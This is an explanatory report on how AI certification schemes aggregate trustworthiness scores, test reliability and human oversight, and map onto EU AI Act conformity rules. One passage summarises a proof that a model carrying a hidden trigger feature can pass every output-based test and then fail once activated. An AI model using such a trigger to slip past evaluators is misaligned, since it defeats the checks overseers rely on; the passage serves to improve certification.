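The weighted average is calculated by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. For chatbot A, this gives 0.4 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 79. Chatbot A passes because its strong reliability offsets its weak transparency. It would pass even with a transparency score of zero, because the other three aspects contribute 71 points. If the certifier instead required at least 60 on every aspect, chatbot A would fail and chatbot B would pass.

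Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking. If reliability and transparency swap weights, so that transparency counts for 40 percent and reliability for 20, chatbot A drops to 68 and chatbot B rises to 80. Moving just three percentage points of weight from reliability to transparency would also put B ahead, and few experts could justify a weight to within three points.

An average also requires scores that are comparable across aspects. In the example, one point of reliability is worth two points of transparency, but it is hard to say what either point represents. Setting a minimum for each aspect avoids this problem because each can be measured in its own unit. A certifier could require a system to answer 95 percent of test questions correctly and to give customers a clear notice that they are talking to a machine, without deciding how many correct answers the notice is worth.

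Minimums also have drawbacks. Someone has to justify each one, and a system just below a minimum fails while an almost identical one passes. If improving one aspect worsens another, there may be no design that meets every minimum. Minimums also give developers no reason to do better than required.

### A ranking of real models

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) shows how weights affect real test results. Steinle, of the American research organisation MITRE, used scores for eight language models from DecodingTrust, a set of trustworthiness tests covering eight aspects, three of which concern robustness. The method is still current, although the models are long outdated. The table gives the weighted averages for three of the models.

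| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each robustness aspect, 8% for each other aspect | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| 30% for toxicity, 10% for each other aspect | 63.6 | 67.4 | 75.8 |
| Equal weights | 69.2 | 72.5 | 74.7 |

The last row is recalculated from the published scores, because Steinle rounded the equal weights up to 13 percent each. GPT-4 scores highest of the three when robustness has the most weight and lowest under the other two sets of weights.

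Even with equal weights, a topic's share of the score depends on how the test designers divided the aspects. Three of the eight aspects cover robustness, so it makes up 37.5 percent of the equally weighted score. Merging those three into one aspect and weighting the resulting six equally would increase Llama 2's lead over GPT-4 from 5.5 points to 12.6. Likewise, a scheme that lists safety, security and reliability separately would give them more combined weight in an equal average than one that groups them under a single heading.

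Models can be compared without weights by eliminating only those that another model beats on every aspect, but this eliminated just one of the eight models. Steinle therefore proposes drawing thousands of sets of weights at random and counting how often each model comes first. When the draws favored no aspect, Llama 2 came first in only 56 percent of them. A certifier could use the same method to check whether a decision depends on a particular choice of weights.

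### How twelve frameworks combine risks

*A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz, Mock and colleagues, *AI and Ethics*, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of how frameworks aggregate risk, meaning how they combine separate assessments into one overall judgement. It covers twelve frameworks, including the Fraunhofer catalogue, which four of the paper's five authors also worked on.

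The team started with an OECD database of AI policies and looked at countries with at least five laws or other public policies on new technologies. It also searched the websites of the European Commission, Parliament and Council for "AI assessment", and checked earlier reviews, especially the one by Xia and colleagues. It selected frameworks from governments, national standardisation bodies, industry associations and AI institutes. It excluded purely academic proposals, company publications, and lists of principles or questions that gave no way to evaluate the answers.

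It then compared the frameworks on four characteristics, each of which can affect the overall result:

1. The notion of risk: whether risk includes only harm or also benefits, and how willing the framework is to accept high risks.
2. The application context: whether the use of a system changes how the framework combines the aspects.
3. Quantification: whether the framework provides measurable indicators, scales with scores, a general recommendation to use numbers, or nothing.
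4. Guidance on aggregation and trade-offs: whether there are detailed rules or only a recommendation to reach an overall judgement.

Most of the frameworks associate risk with harm, and only NIST's includes positive effects in its notion of risk. Many don't define risk precisely. Frameworks that aim to minimise risk are about as common as those that accept high risks for the sake of benefits. Frameworks that ask assessors to analyse benefits tend to allow more trade-offs. EU law contains both approaches. A medical device can go on the market if its benefits outweigh its risks, whereas the Commission's draft of the AI Act aimed to make risks as low as possible.

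The main finding concerns context. Frameworks with only general guidance let assessors weigh the aspects differently for each application. Frameworks with complete rules do not. Three kinds of rule appear among the twelve:

- Taking the highest risk level of any dimension, as in the criticality pyramid of Germany's Data Ethics Commission and a human rights framework from the Alan Turing Institute in the UK.
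- Averaging the scores, as in the VCIO model, which divides values into criteria, indicators and observable facts.
- Adding some sets of scores and subtracting others. One questionnaire gives points for the context too, but they don't change how much the other answers count.

None of these rules adjusts the weights to the application. Taking the highest risk level prevents a low risk from offsetting a high one, but it gives the same result to a system with one serious problem and a system with six.

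Half of the frameworks explain how to quantify at least some risks, while four use only qualitative scales. Most of the numbers are scores assigned to qualitative judgements. In one framework, a "moderate" impact on people's rights or freedoms gets two points and "little to no impact" gets one. A result calculated to two decimal places can therefore still depend on an assessor's judgement. Very few indicators can be measured objectively, though the number of people whose rights a system affects is one that can.

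The team examined five frameworks in more depth and found that some assess technical failures, while others assess the harm that may follow. A safeguard can stop a failure from causing harm. An assessor can judge the possible harm from the system's use alone, but has to examine the system itself to judge how likely it is to fail. Averaging the two kinds of assessment would mix the likelihood of failure with the possible harm.

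Schmitz and colleagues also illustrate why a universal formula is unlikely to work for transparency. At an electric car charging station, a sticker saying that an AI model estimates the charging time may be enough, and an assessor could measure the sticker's size and position. Doctors who use AI to classify strokes from brain scans need detailed documentation of where the system works and where it fails. An assessor who counted the pages of that documentation would learn little about whether the doctors understood it.

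The team recommends that ethical, legal and domain experts write profiles for particular uses, stating how important each dimension is and what benefits to expect. Assessors could depart from a profile if they justified it. Separately, researchers would develop standard lists of technical risks, metrics and tests for each type of model or function, which assessors could use across many applications. The team also wants the EU's planned standard on conformity assessment to include an aggregation method, and wants the other nine standards the Commission requested for the AI Act to apply that method consistently.

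This would make assessments of similar systems more comparable while letting the weights vary between uses. The experts who write a profile would still have to make value judgements, such as how much fairness matters compared with reliability in hiring, but they would do so in public and before they knew which applicant for certification would benefit.

### Harm to individuals

Schmitz and colleagues cite a deeper objection from the legal scholar Kaminski, who argues that nobody can properly quantify a violation of fundamental rights, and that aggregating risks leads to trade-offs for society as a whole that may neglect harm to individuals and their compensation.

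Some of this aggregation happens within a single aspect. Suppose an insurance chatbot correctly answers 97 percent of 10,000 customer questions. It gets 98 percent of the 9,500 questions from fluent speakers right, but only 78 percent of the 500 from people still learning the language. The chatbot would meet a 95 percent minimum for reliability, even though more than one in five of its answers to the learners are wrong.

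A separate minimum for each group would reveal this problem if the certifier knew which groups to test. It would not help the customer who lost insurance cover because of one wrong answer. That person needs a way to complain and seek compensation, which no score can replace. Counting the people affected has a similar weakness, because a grave harm to a few people can look smaller than a minor inconvenience to thousands.

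### How named schemes decide

Some evaluation tools calculate a weighted score. *ComplAI* (2022), a framework for testing machine-learning models, produces an "AI Trust factor" from scores for aspects such as fairness, robustness and explainability. Users choose both the weights and the scores to include. This flexibility is convenient for a developer comparing several models for the same task, but an applicant for certification could use it to leave out the aspect on which its system did worst.

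*AgentAudit* (2026), which evaluates AI agents, combines ten scores into a weighted total, but caps the total at 30 out of 100 if the score for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower. If all ten weights were equal, an agent that scored 20 on security and 95 on everything else would average 87.5, but the cap would reduce its total to 30. If it scored 30 on security instead, the cap would not apply and its total would be 88.5.

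The cap applies to only three of the ten scores. An agent that scored zero for alignment and 95 for everything else would still get 85.5 overall. The choice of which scores the cap applies to can therefore matter more than the weights.

TÜV Austria's TRUSTED AI scheme requires systems to meet minimums for measured performance, an approach that *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) recommends putting at the core of European standards. Good documentation therefore cannot make up for a failed performance test, but this approach does not establish how to weigh properties that are hard to measure.

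The Fraunhofer catalogue uses reasoned judgement, and its ratings of each dimension as low, medium or high act as rough weights. An assessor has to consider, for instance, whether a measure that reduces a risk in one dimension increases a risk in another with a higher rating. Poretschkin and colleagues mention that some definitions of fairness can conflict with high accuracy if the real-world test data are unfair. Judging such conflicts case by case takes context into account better than a formula, but two assessors could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

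| Scheme or framework | How it reaches an overall result | Can a strong aspect offset a weak one? |
|---|---|---|
| Data Ethics Commission and Alan Turing Institute | Highest risk level of any dimension | No |
| VCIO model | Average of scores | Yes |
| *ComplAI* | Weighted sum, with weights chosen by the user | Yes |
| *AgentAudit* | Weighted sum with a cap | Yes, unless one of three scores is critically low |
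| TRUSTED AI | Minimums for measured performance, within a wider audit | Not if measured performance is below its minimum |
| Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues | Reasoned judgement across dimensions | Sometimes, if a conflict makes the gap unavoidable |
| AI Verify | Report without a pass mark | No overall decision |

### The number of objectives and their weight

The decision rule also determines how much an aspect with few objectives matters. If a certifier required applicants to meet 90 percent of CertAInty's 139 objectives, an applicant could miss 13, including both safety objectives, and still be certified.

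If the certifier instead required 80 percent under each aspect, the applicant could miss up to 12 of the 62 human oversight objectives but would have to meet both safety objectives, since meeting only one would be 50 percent. Each safety objective would then carry more weight than each human oversight objective. The certifier could also treat both safety objectives as critical and refuse the certificate if the applicant failed either one.

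The number of objectives still matters if failing any one of them blocks the certificate, because a longer list gives an applicant more chances to fail. If an applicant had an independent 1 percent chance of failing each objective, it would have a 46 percent chance of failing at least one of the 62 human oversight objectives and a 2 percent chance of failing at least one of the two safety objectives.

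These rules are all hypothetical, because CertX has no known public rule for combining its findings under CertAInty. To find out which aspects could prevent certification, an applicant would have to ask which failures CertX treats as critical and whether good results elsewhere can make up for the other failures.

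## Why are some aspects backed by tests and others mostly by documents?

The kind of evidence that schemes collect differs from aspect to aspect. Applicants usually have to back claims about reliability with measurements, but they can often meet a requirement on human oversight with a written description. One possible reason is that scheme designers require tests where metrics exist or where software can run the tests. They may also follow their source documents, or rely on an older certificate to cover a subject. Each explanation fits some aspects better than others.

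### Metrics and automation

CertAInty covered reliability and transparency first because their technical checks were easier to automate. According to Forster and colleagues, checks of human oversight are harder to automate because oversight depends on how people interact with a system. They found no established technical methods or metrics for human oversight, and no universally accepted metrics for fairness.

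The team's software pipeline fits this account. When a developer changes the model's code or data, the pipeline retrains the model and runs tests for transparency, reliability, safety and cybersecurity, but the published description includes none for human oversight. Most of the tests come from five open-source collections. Captum, Alibi and AIX360 explain a model's outputs, ART attacks models to find weaknesses, and UQ360 measures uncertainty. None is designed to study the people who supervise a system.

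The team's catalogue of 95 technical methods is less clear evidence, because the team's papers sometimes describe the methods as covering reliability alone and sometimes as covering several aspects. In their discussion, Forster and colleagues even include human oversight among these aspects, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that it lacks established methods. The papers do not list the methods by aspect, so readers cannot tell how many tests each aspect has.

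A check can also be automated without producing a clear result. Software can generate an explanation of a model's output, but someone still has to judge whether the explanation is good. Denzel and colleagues note a lack of research on metrics for explanations. Transparency therefore has many automated methods but few agreed ways to decide whether a system passes.

Fairness metrics, by contrast, are easy to compute, but experts disagree about which to use and for which groups of people. A certifier can deal with this by requiring applicants to choose and justify a definition before testing, as the Fraunhofer catalogue does. For human oversight, a certifier would first have to work out what to measure and how.

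### Source documents and older certificates

The 38 sources behind CertAInty probably widened the gap between aspects backed by tests and those backed mostly by documents. Denzel and colleagues found that earlier certification initiatives described processes in detail but were vague about which technical methods to use to evaluate a system. The team therefore took its objectives from laws, standards and guidance, and looked for tests in machine-learning research, which has many methods for perturbing images but few for checking whether a human supervisor is paying attention.

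This may be one reason CertAInty has so few MOCs per human oversight objective. The team could check this, because each entry in its requirements database has a field for references.

Some schemes demand little on security partly because older certificates already cover it. TÜV Austria's TRUSTED AI catalogue covers only a baseline of software security. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, systems with relevant risks need separate certification under standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, for information security management, or IEC 62443, for the security of industrial control systems. The catalogue also limits data protection to core requirements, because complying with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation involves much more than AI. CertX already certifies functional safety and cybersecurity, which may have influenced CertAInty in a similar way.

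This division of labour works only if the other certificate covers the model. ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard, so a company can hold the certificate even if nobody has tried to attack its model. TÜV Austria therefore keeps some AI-specific checks, which require applicants to assess how someone might attack the model, consider defences and test the model with state-of-the-art attack algorithms. The catalogue does not refer to a comparable certificate for human oversight or fairness, so older certificates do not explain why those aspects are assessed mostly through documents.

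Accreditation may also favour documents. Schweighofer and colleagues observed in September 2025 that accredited schemes concentrated on management practices or on individual aspects of performance. They attributed this mainly to the technical methods, which were still being researched and were changing quickly. TÜV Austria's own scheme was not accredited at the time.

### A fog test and a stop button

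In their trial on construction sites, Billeter and colleagues tested whether a model could still find vehicles in bad weather. The operating conditions included snow, rain, fog, sand and dust, so the team added each of these to the images at five levels, from light to heavy, and measured the model's performance. Another tester could repeat this on the same images and should get nearly the same result. If the model missed too many vehicles in heavy fog, the applicant could improve it or exclude heavy fog from the operating conditions.

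A requirement on human oversight might instead ask the applicant to describe how an operator can stop the system. The applicant could do this in one page that identifies the stop button, who may press it and how to restart the system. A technician could also test the button, for example by checking that a machine halts within half a second. But the button prevents harm only if the operator notices the problem, understands it and reacts in time, which neither the description nor the test can establish.

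A fatal accident in the United States in 2018 illustrates the difference. A self-driving car with an operator on board to supervise it struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, says the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to become complacent, and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. On paper, the car had human oversight. The article, published while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the Act should require tests of human oversight.

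### Experiments with human overseers

In one such experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. These came either from an AI designed to be fair or from a generic AI that discriminated. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent its discrimination.

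The professionals followed the AI's advice in only 55 percent of cases, so the cause was not simply blind trust in the machine. EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission group involved in the study, described them as largely ignoring the advice. They tended to accept recommendations that matched their own discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias, but bias by nationality remained. In this experiment, using a fairer model therefore reduced discrimination more than having people supervise a less fair one.

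That matters for schemes that rely on oversight to make up for weak fairness requirements. *Better together*, a legal article, examines how the EU AI Act expects human involvement to improve fairness. Article 14 of the Act tasks overseers of high-risk systems with understanding and responding to anomalous outputs, which can include unfair ones. If a scheme has only documents for both oversight and fairness, it has no evidence that anyone would notice discrimination.

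Advice from an AI can also make people's judgement worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw a risk score before making decisions. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity, because participants anchored on the number. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. A certifier would miss this effect if they tested a skin-lesion classifier on its own and then checked that a doctor reviewed its outputs.

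It is also hard to give overseers meaningful help, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI that is usually, but not always, right. In one, participants interacted freely with the AI, with or without an intervention beforehand. In the other, two groups checked long answers from GPT-4 by researching them online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate its claims. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the errors of current models may be rarer and harder to spot.

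These experiments cannot show how well people will oversee a particular product. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and proxy measures. Bank employees may be more careful with real loans than with invented ones, or less careful at the end of a long day.

The experiments show that oversight can be measured. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. A scheme could require an applicant to mix known errors into the overseers' normal work and count how many they catch. It would also have to count the correct outputs they reject.

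Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Its overseer corrects 30 of them but also overturns 4 percent of the 950 correct outputs, or 38 cases. The total is now 20 + 38 = 58 errors, more than the model made alone. This might be acceptable in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, but to judge that, the certifier would need to know both how many errors the overseer corrected and how many the overseer introduced.

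Such a test would cost much more than a test on stored images. The certifier would need enough overseers with the right training, and might have to repeat the test months later in case their attention had declined. The result would also apply mainly to the workplace where the test was run, because another customer might give the same system to people with less training or less time.

### CertAInty on skin lesions

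The CertAInty team has published trials on two systems. Denzel and colleagues applied six of the scheme's objectives, three on transparency and three on reliability, to a neural network that classifies skin lesions. They used a public collection of 25,331 images in nine diagnostic categories. They left out the other aspects because a full assessment would have been too long for the paper.

To test reliability, the team simulated noise from a camera's electronics and changes in lighting, running 1,000 simulations per test image at each level. The table shows the results for two levels of each disturbance. The calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right.

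| Disturbance | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, smaller change | 72.6% | ±7 points | 0.09 |
| Lighting, larger change | 71.1% | ±15 points | 0.14 |
| Noise, weaker | 71.3% | ±13 points | 0.10 |
| Noise, stronger | 69.7% | ±21 points | 0.16 |
| Both, lower level | 69.1% | ±29 points | 0.18 |
| Both, higher level | 67.5% | ±35 points | 0.21 |

Mean accuracy differs by only about five points between the best and worst rows, but the calibration error more than doubles, so a doctor would have less reason to trust the model's stated confidence when the image was poor. The intervals also become very wide. The last one runs from 32.5 to 102.5 percent and is only a rough guide, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. The paper sets no minimum accuracy, so these measurements do not lead to a pass or a fail.

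For transparency, the team produced maps showing which parts of an image counted for or against a classification. The map for one malignant melanoma seemed to fit the signs doctors look for. Other maps showed differences between a properly trained model and a badly configured one, which could help developers find faults. But a person had to interpret every map, and the paper reports no test of whether the maps helped physicians, their main intended audience.

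### CertAInty on construction vehicles

Billeter and colleagues assessed only reliability. Their model had to find seven types of construction vehicles in a collection of 12,963 images. The team set a goal of more than 90 percent precision, averaged across the types. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, while recall is the share of the vehicles present that it finds. The team says the goal was arbitrary because the purpose was to try out the scheme.

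The team trained the model until it met the goal on the validation images. The table shows the trained model's results on the test images.

| Vehicle | Share of vehicles in the data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavator | 25% | 94% | 85% |
| Dump truck | 23% | 85% | 62% |
| Loader | 19% | 95% | 85% |
| Roller | 19% | 85% | 95% |
| Bulldozer | 6% | 89% | 97% |
| Grader | 5% | 87% | 96% |
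| Mobile crane | 3% | 75% | 59% |

The average precision in this table is 87 percent, so the model missed the goal on the test images. Billeter and colleagues do not comment on this. The model also failed to detect about four in ten mobile cranes and almost as large a share of dump trucks. The figures for cranes are uncertain because the test set contained only about 23 cranes, but dump trucks are among the most common vehicles in the data. An applicant who chose precision as the only metric would not have had to report these missed vehicles.

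The simulated weather and camera faults reduced performance considerably, especially in combination. But the team had not yet set target ranges for these conditions, and it did not test attacks or changes over time, which a complete assessment would include. The tests were feasible in both CertAInty trials, but the team still had to decide which results would be good enough.

### An art installation and the Fraunhofer catalogue

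*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes an attempt to certify part of RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. Visitors watch a film about a riot while a webcam captures their faces. Software classifies each visitor's expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. The researchers chose RIOT because its emotion-recognition software is open source and fairly well documented. They had to assume which model version the installation used, because its makers had not disclosed this.

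The researchers rated all six dimensions of the Fraunhofer catalogue but examined only two in detail.

| Dimension | Rating | Result of the detailed assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Medium | Not certifiable without significant improvements |
| Reliability | Medium | Certifiable with better testing and documentation |
| Autonomy and control | Medium | Not assessed |
| Data protection | Medium | Not assessed |
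| Transparency | Low | Not assessed |
| Safety and security | Low | Not assessed |

The two dimensions with a low rating needed no further examination. The researchers left out the dimensions of data protection and of autonomy and control to keep the study manageable, but a real certification would have had to include both. The trial therefore does not show whether the catalogue works for human oversight.

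The software failed on fairness because its documentation defined neither fairness criteria nor the groups to compare, according to a shorter paper, *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (2025). The researchers therefore did not apply any fairness metric, and the trial could not show whether the software recognised fear equally well in everyone or much less well in, for example, older people. Normally, the developers could have chosen the groups and run the tests, but they had stopped working on the software years earlier.

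The result for reliability also came from documents, including test results that the developers had published. Autischer and colleagues found that assessments under the catalogue rely only on documentation, with no direct examination of code. This makes it easier to assess a company's system without seeing trade secrets, but assessors have to trust that the developers ran their tests properly. An aspect "backed by tests" may therefore involve no test by the certifier. The researchers suggest adding technical checkpoints.

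### What TÜV Austria's auditors found

TÜV Austria's auditors have examined several AI systems that were already in use. Schweighofer and colleagues do not identify the systems or report how many passed, but they describe mistakes that the auditors encountered:

- Data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during development. For example, developers put images from the same video into both the training and the test data.
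- Poorly defined domains. One example is a system meant for all of Europe whose developers trained and tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland.
- Neglected bias, such as data in which some groups are underrepresented.
- Missing drift controls, so that nobody notices when the inputs or the correct outputs change after release.

Data leakage can make a test report misleading even if every number in it is correct. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a well-known model for detecting pneumonia, which used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. In the first version, the developers divided the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and validation data. The model could do well by memorising features of individual patients. Its performance fell when the developers kept each patient's images in the same set.

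The auditors also found that some developers had used image filters to simulate operating conditions instead of collecting real images. Both CertAInty trials relied on simulated disturbances too. Simulation makes it easy to test many conditions, but a certifier would still need some real images taken in fog or poor light to check that the simulation is realistic.

Under TÜV Austria's approach, auditors can measure accuracy and robustness, and they can measure fairness once the applicant has defined it. Schweighofer and colleagues classify transparency and user controllability as qualitative. They state that user controllability, a person's ability to intervene in the system's functioning in good time, cannot be quantified. Societal and ethical responsibility is partly quantitative and partly qualitative.

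### The case for putting statistical tests first

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms argue that someone has to test a finished model on new cases drawn at random from its application domain, much as researchers test medicines in randomised trials. Small changes in how developers train a deep neural network can produce a very different model, and a model that handles three or four cases correctly may fail on the next. A description of the development process therefore cannot establish how well the finished model works.

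Doms and co-authors criticise the draft EU AI Act for requiring a huge volume of documentation without defining any testable level of quality. In their view, human oversight, logging and protection against attacks are important but "come second". Doms works for TÜV Austria, which has a commercial interest in quality testing, but the argument does not depend on that.

Nessler and colleagues also oppose two common substitutes for such tests, representative training data and fixed test sets. Some regulations require representative training data to try to ensure fairness, but individual examples can affect training very unequally, so a model may still discriminate. The only reliable check is to test the finished model against a defined goal. A fixed test set would not work for certification because information about it would eventually reach developers and influence their models.

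How a tester samples the test cases can change the result considerably. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80 percent of which are blue and 20 percent red. If the system classified every blue part correctly and every red part incorrectly, it would score about 80 percent on a simple random sample but 50 percent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. The applicant therefore has to specify the sampling method along with the domain, so that others can interpret and repeat the test.

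The same reasoning applies to groups of people. But if a certifier sets a minimum for each group, a system becomes more likely to pass at least one by luck. Suppose a system falls just short of ten minimums and has an independent 5 percent chance of passing each test anyway. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A common correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, but the tester then needs more cases to confirm that a good system meets the minimums.

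### What statistical tests leave out

Random tests are a poor measure of security, as Nessler and colleagues acknowledge. Attackers look for inputs that rarely or never occur in normal use, and a random sample is unlikely to contain them.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove a more general limit on testing in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. Suppose one model gives each input x a score s(x), from which it derives its output. A second model instead uses s′(x) = s(x) + W·v(x), where v is a feature that is zero for every case in the test domain and W is a large weight. The two models give identical outputs throughout that domain, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and results on any other measure based on those outputs. If v becomes nonzero after release, perhaps because someone activates a hidden trigger, the second model can fail while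 the first continues to work.

No number of tests from the same domain can reveal the difference between the two models. A certifier would have to examine how the model computes its outputs, or test it under the conditions that activate the feature. The proof shows that such pairs of models can exist, not that they are common. Still, it gives certifiers a reason to ask for access to the model's internal workings, which companies that offer a model only through an online service may be unwilling to provide.

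Another objection is that a scheme built around statistics covers the social aspects in too little detail. TRUSTED AI gives this some support. Schweighofer and colleagues describe 13 sections of functional requirements, with typical mistakes for each, but cover ethics and data privacy in a few paragraphs. The full catalogue is not public and may cover these subjects in more detail. The ethics pillar begins with whether anyone should build the system at all, a question that measuring error rates cannot answer.

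Human oversight is different because much of it concerns how people behave. Nessler and colleagues expect users to mistrust an AI assistant at first and become overconfident later. They propose giving users information about the system's domain, risks and test results. A certifier would need to test whether this information makes people better at noticing errors, because by their own reasoning a description of the information would not be enough. User controllability is also easier to measure than Schweighofer and colleagues suggest. A certifier could introduce faults without warning and record how many the operators notice and how long they take to stop the system.

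## Which EU AI Act requirements do standards and schemes leave uncovered?

In early December 2026, the only harmonised standard known to support the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems covered quality management. Providers had none for risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Certification schemes such as CertAInty cover many of the same subjects, but their certificates don't have the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

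The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is products, such as medical devices and lifts, or their safety components, that fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I and require outside assessment under those laws. The second is systems used for purposes listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the examples of software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit.

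### What providers have to do

Most of the obligations fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. The table summarises the provider's main obligations.

| Article | Subject | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep reviewing them throughout the system's life |
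| 10 | Data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and look for biases |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write documentation that demonstrates compliance before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Logging | Build the system so that it automatically records events |
| 13 | Transparency | Enable deployers to interpret the outputs, and give them instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations |
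| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each and maintain it throughout the system's life |
| 17 | Quality management | Have documented policies and procedures for complying with the Act |

These articles do not match the usual aspects of trustworthiness one to one. Fairness, for example, has no article of its own, but Article 10 covers biases in the data and Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. A scheme without fairness requirements therefore leaves parts of both articles uncovered.

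Privacy has no article either, mainly because the General Data Protection Regulation already covers it. CertAInty's lack of a privacy aspect is therefore a smaller gap under the AI Act than under the High-Level Expert Group's list. On transparency, CertAInty goes further than Article 13, which is about informing deployers. It also has objectives for explanations to the people a system affects. Their rights to information come from other parts of the Act.

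The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The maker of a skin-lesion classifier must therefore choose its target before seeing the test results, but the Act does not say whether detecting 90 percent of malignant lesions is enough. A standard could give more specific guidance, at least on how to choose and justify the target.

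### Who assesses conformity

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the requirements. Some assessments involve a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work), but many do not.

| Type of high-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
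| Annex III: biometrics | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex III: the other seven areas, such as employment and education | The provider |
| Annex I, Section A: products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires, which is often a notified body |
| Annex I, Section B: sectors such as aviation, cars and now machinery | Whoever the law on that sector requires |

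The Act therefore does not make outside certification mandatory for all high-risk systems. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirm this. They state that the Annex III part of the notified-body list currently concerns only biometric systems, and that a product does not automatically need outside assessment because it contains high-risk AI.

A provider that assesses its own system checks that its quality management complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as documented. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party assessment ending in a declaration. Authorities can still investigate the system later. A company that sells CV-sorting software could voluntarily have it certified under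 a scheme such as CertAInty, but it would still have to sign the declaration and take responsibility for it.

A notified body can collect much stronger evidence. Where necessary, it can examine the training, validation and test data, demand further tests, or run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It can also get access to the model once it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking compliance. Human oversight of AI systems used in hiring, lending or education will usually not receive this scrutiny, because the provider does the assessment.

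Notified bodies can also have gaps in their competence. The 2026 amendments introduced codes that define which systems each body may assess, with 11 for product laws, three for biometrics and eight for types of AI technology. To assess a skin-lesion classifier that counts as a medical device, a body would need the code for systems that process images and video as well as the right product code, so experience with medical devices alone would not be enough.

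To avoid a shortage of assessors, the European Union temporarily lets notified bodies that already work under the product laws assess high-risk AI. Their existing notification must show that they meet certain requirements, including on independence and competence, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### From a standard to a presumption of conformity

Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, but it changes how a provider can demonstrate compliance. This takes several steps:

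1. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write a standard that supports particular legal requirements.
2. The standards bodies draft the standard, consult on it and adopt it.
3. The Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the requirements that it aims to cover.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers.
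6. The provider has to demonstrate compliance with all other requirements directly, using its own evidence and arguments.

A published standard gives no presumption of conformity unless the European Commission has cited it, and even then the presumption is limited to the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each harmonised standard for the Act will have an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission says it needs this information both to assess a standard and to publish its reference.

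If a company that sells CV-sorting software followed the cited standard on quality management, an authority would presume that the company meets Article 17. But if the authority asked whether the training data were representative, the company would have to explain how it selected the data, which groups it compared and why it considered the results good enough. If the Commission later cited a standard on data sets that covered representativeness but not bias, the company could rely on that standard for representativeness but would still have to make its own case on bias.

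If harmonised standards do not cover all the relevant requirements, or a provider does not apply them in full, Article 17 requires the quality management system to set out how the provider will meet the rest. The provider therefore needs its own list of uncovered requirements. Even when a system is presumed to comply because it follows harmonised standards, an authority can still show that it does not.

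Gaps in coverage can also affect whether a system needs outside assessment. A provider of a biometric system can assess it alone only if harmonised standards or common specifications exist and the provider applies them in full. Some product laws likewise let manufacturers avoid outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if such standards or specifications also cover all of the Act's requirements for the system (Articles 8 to 15).

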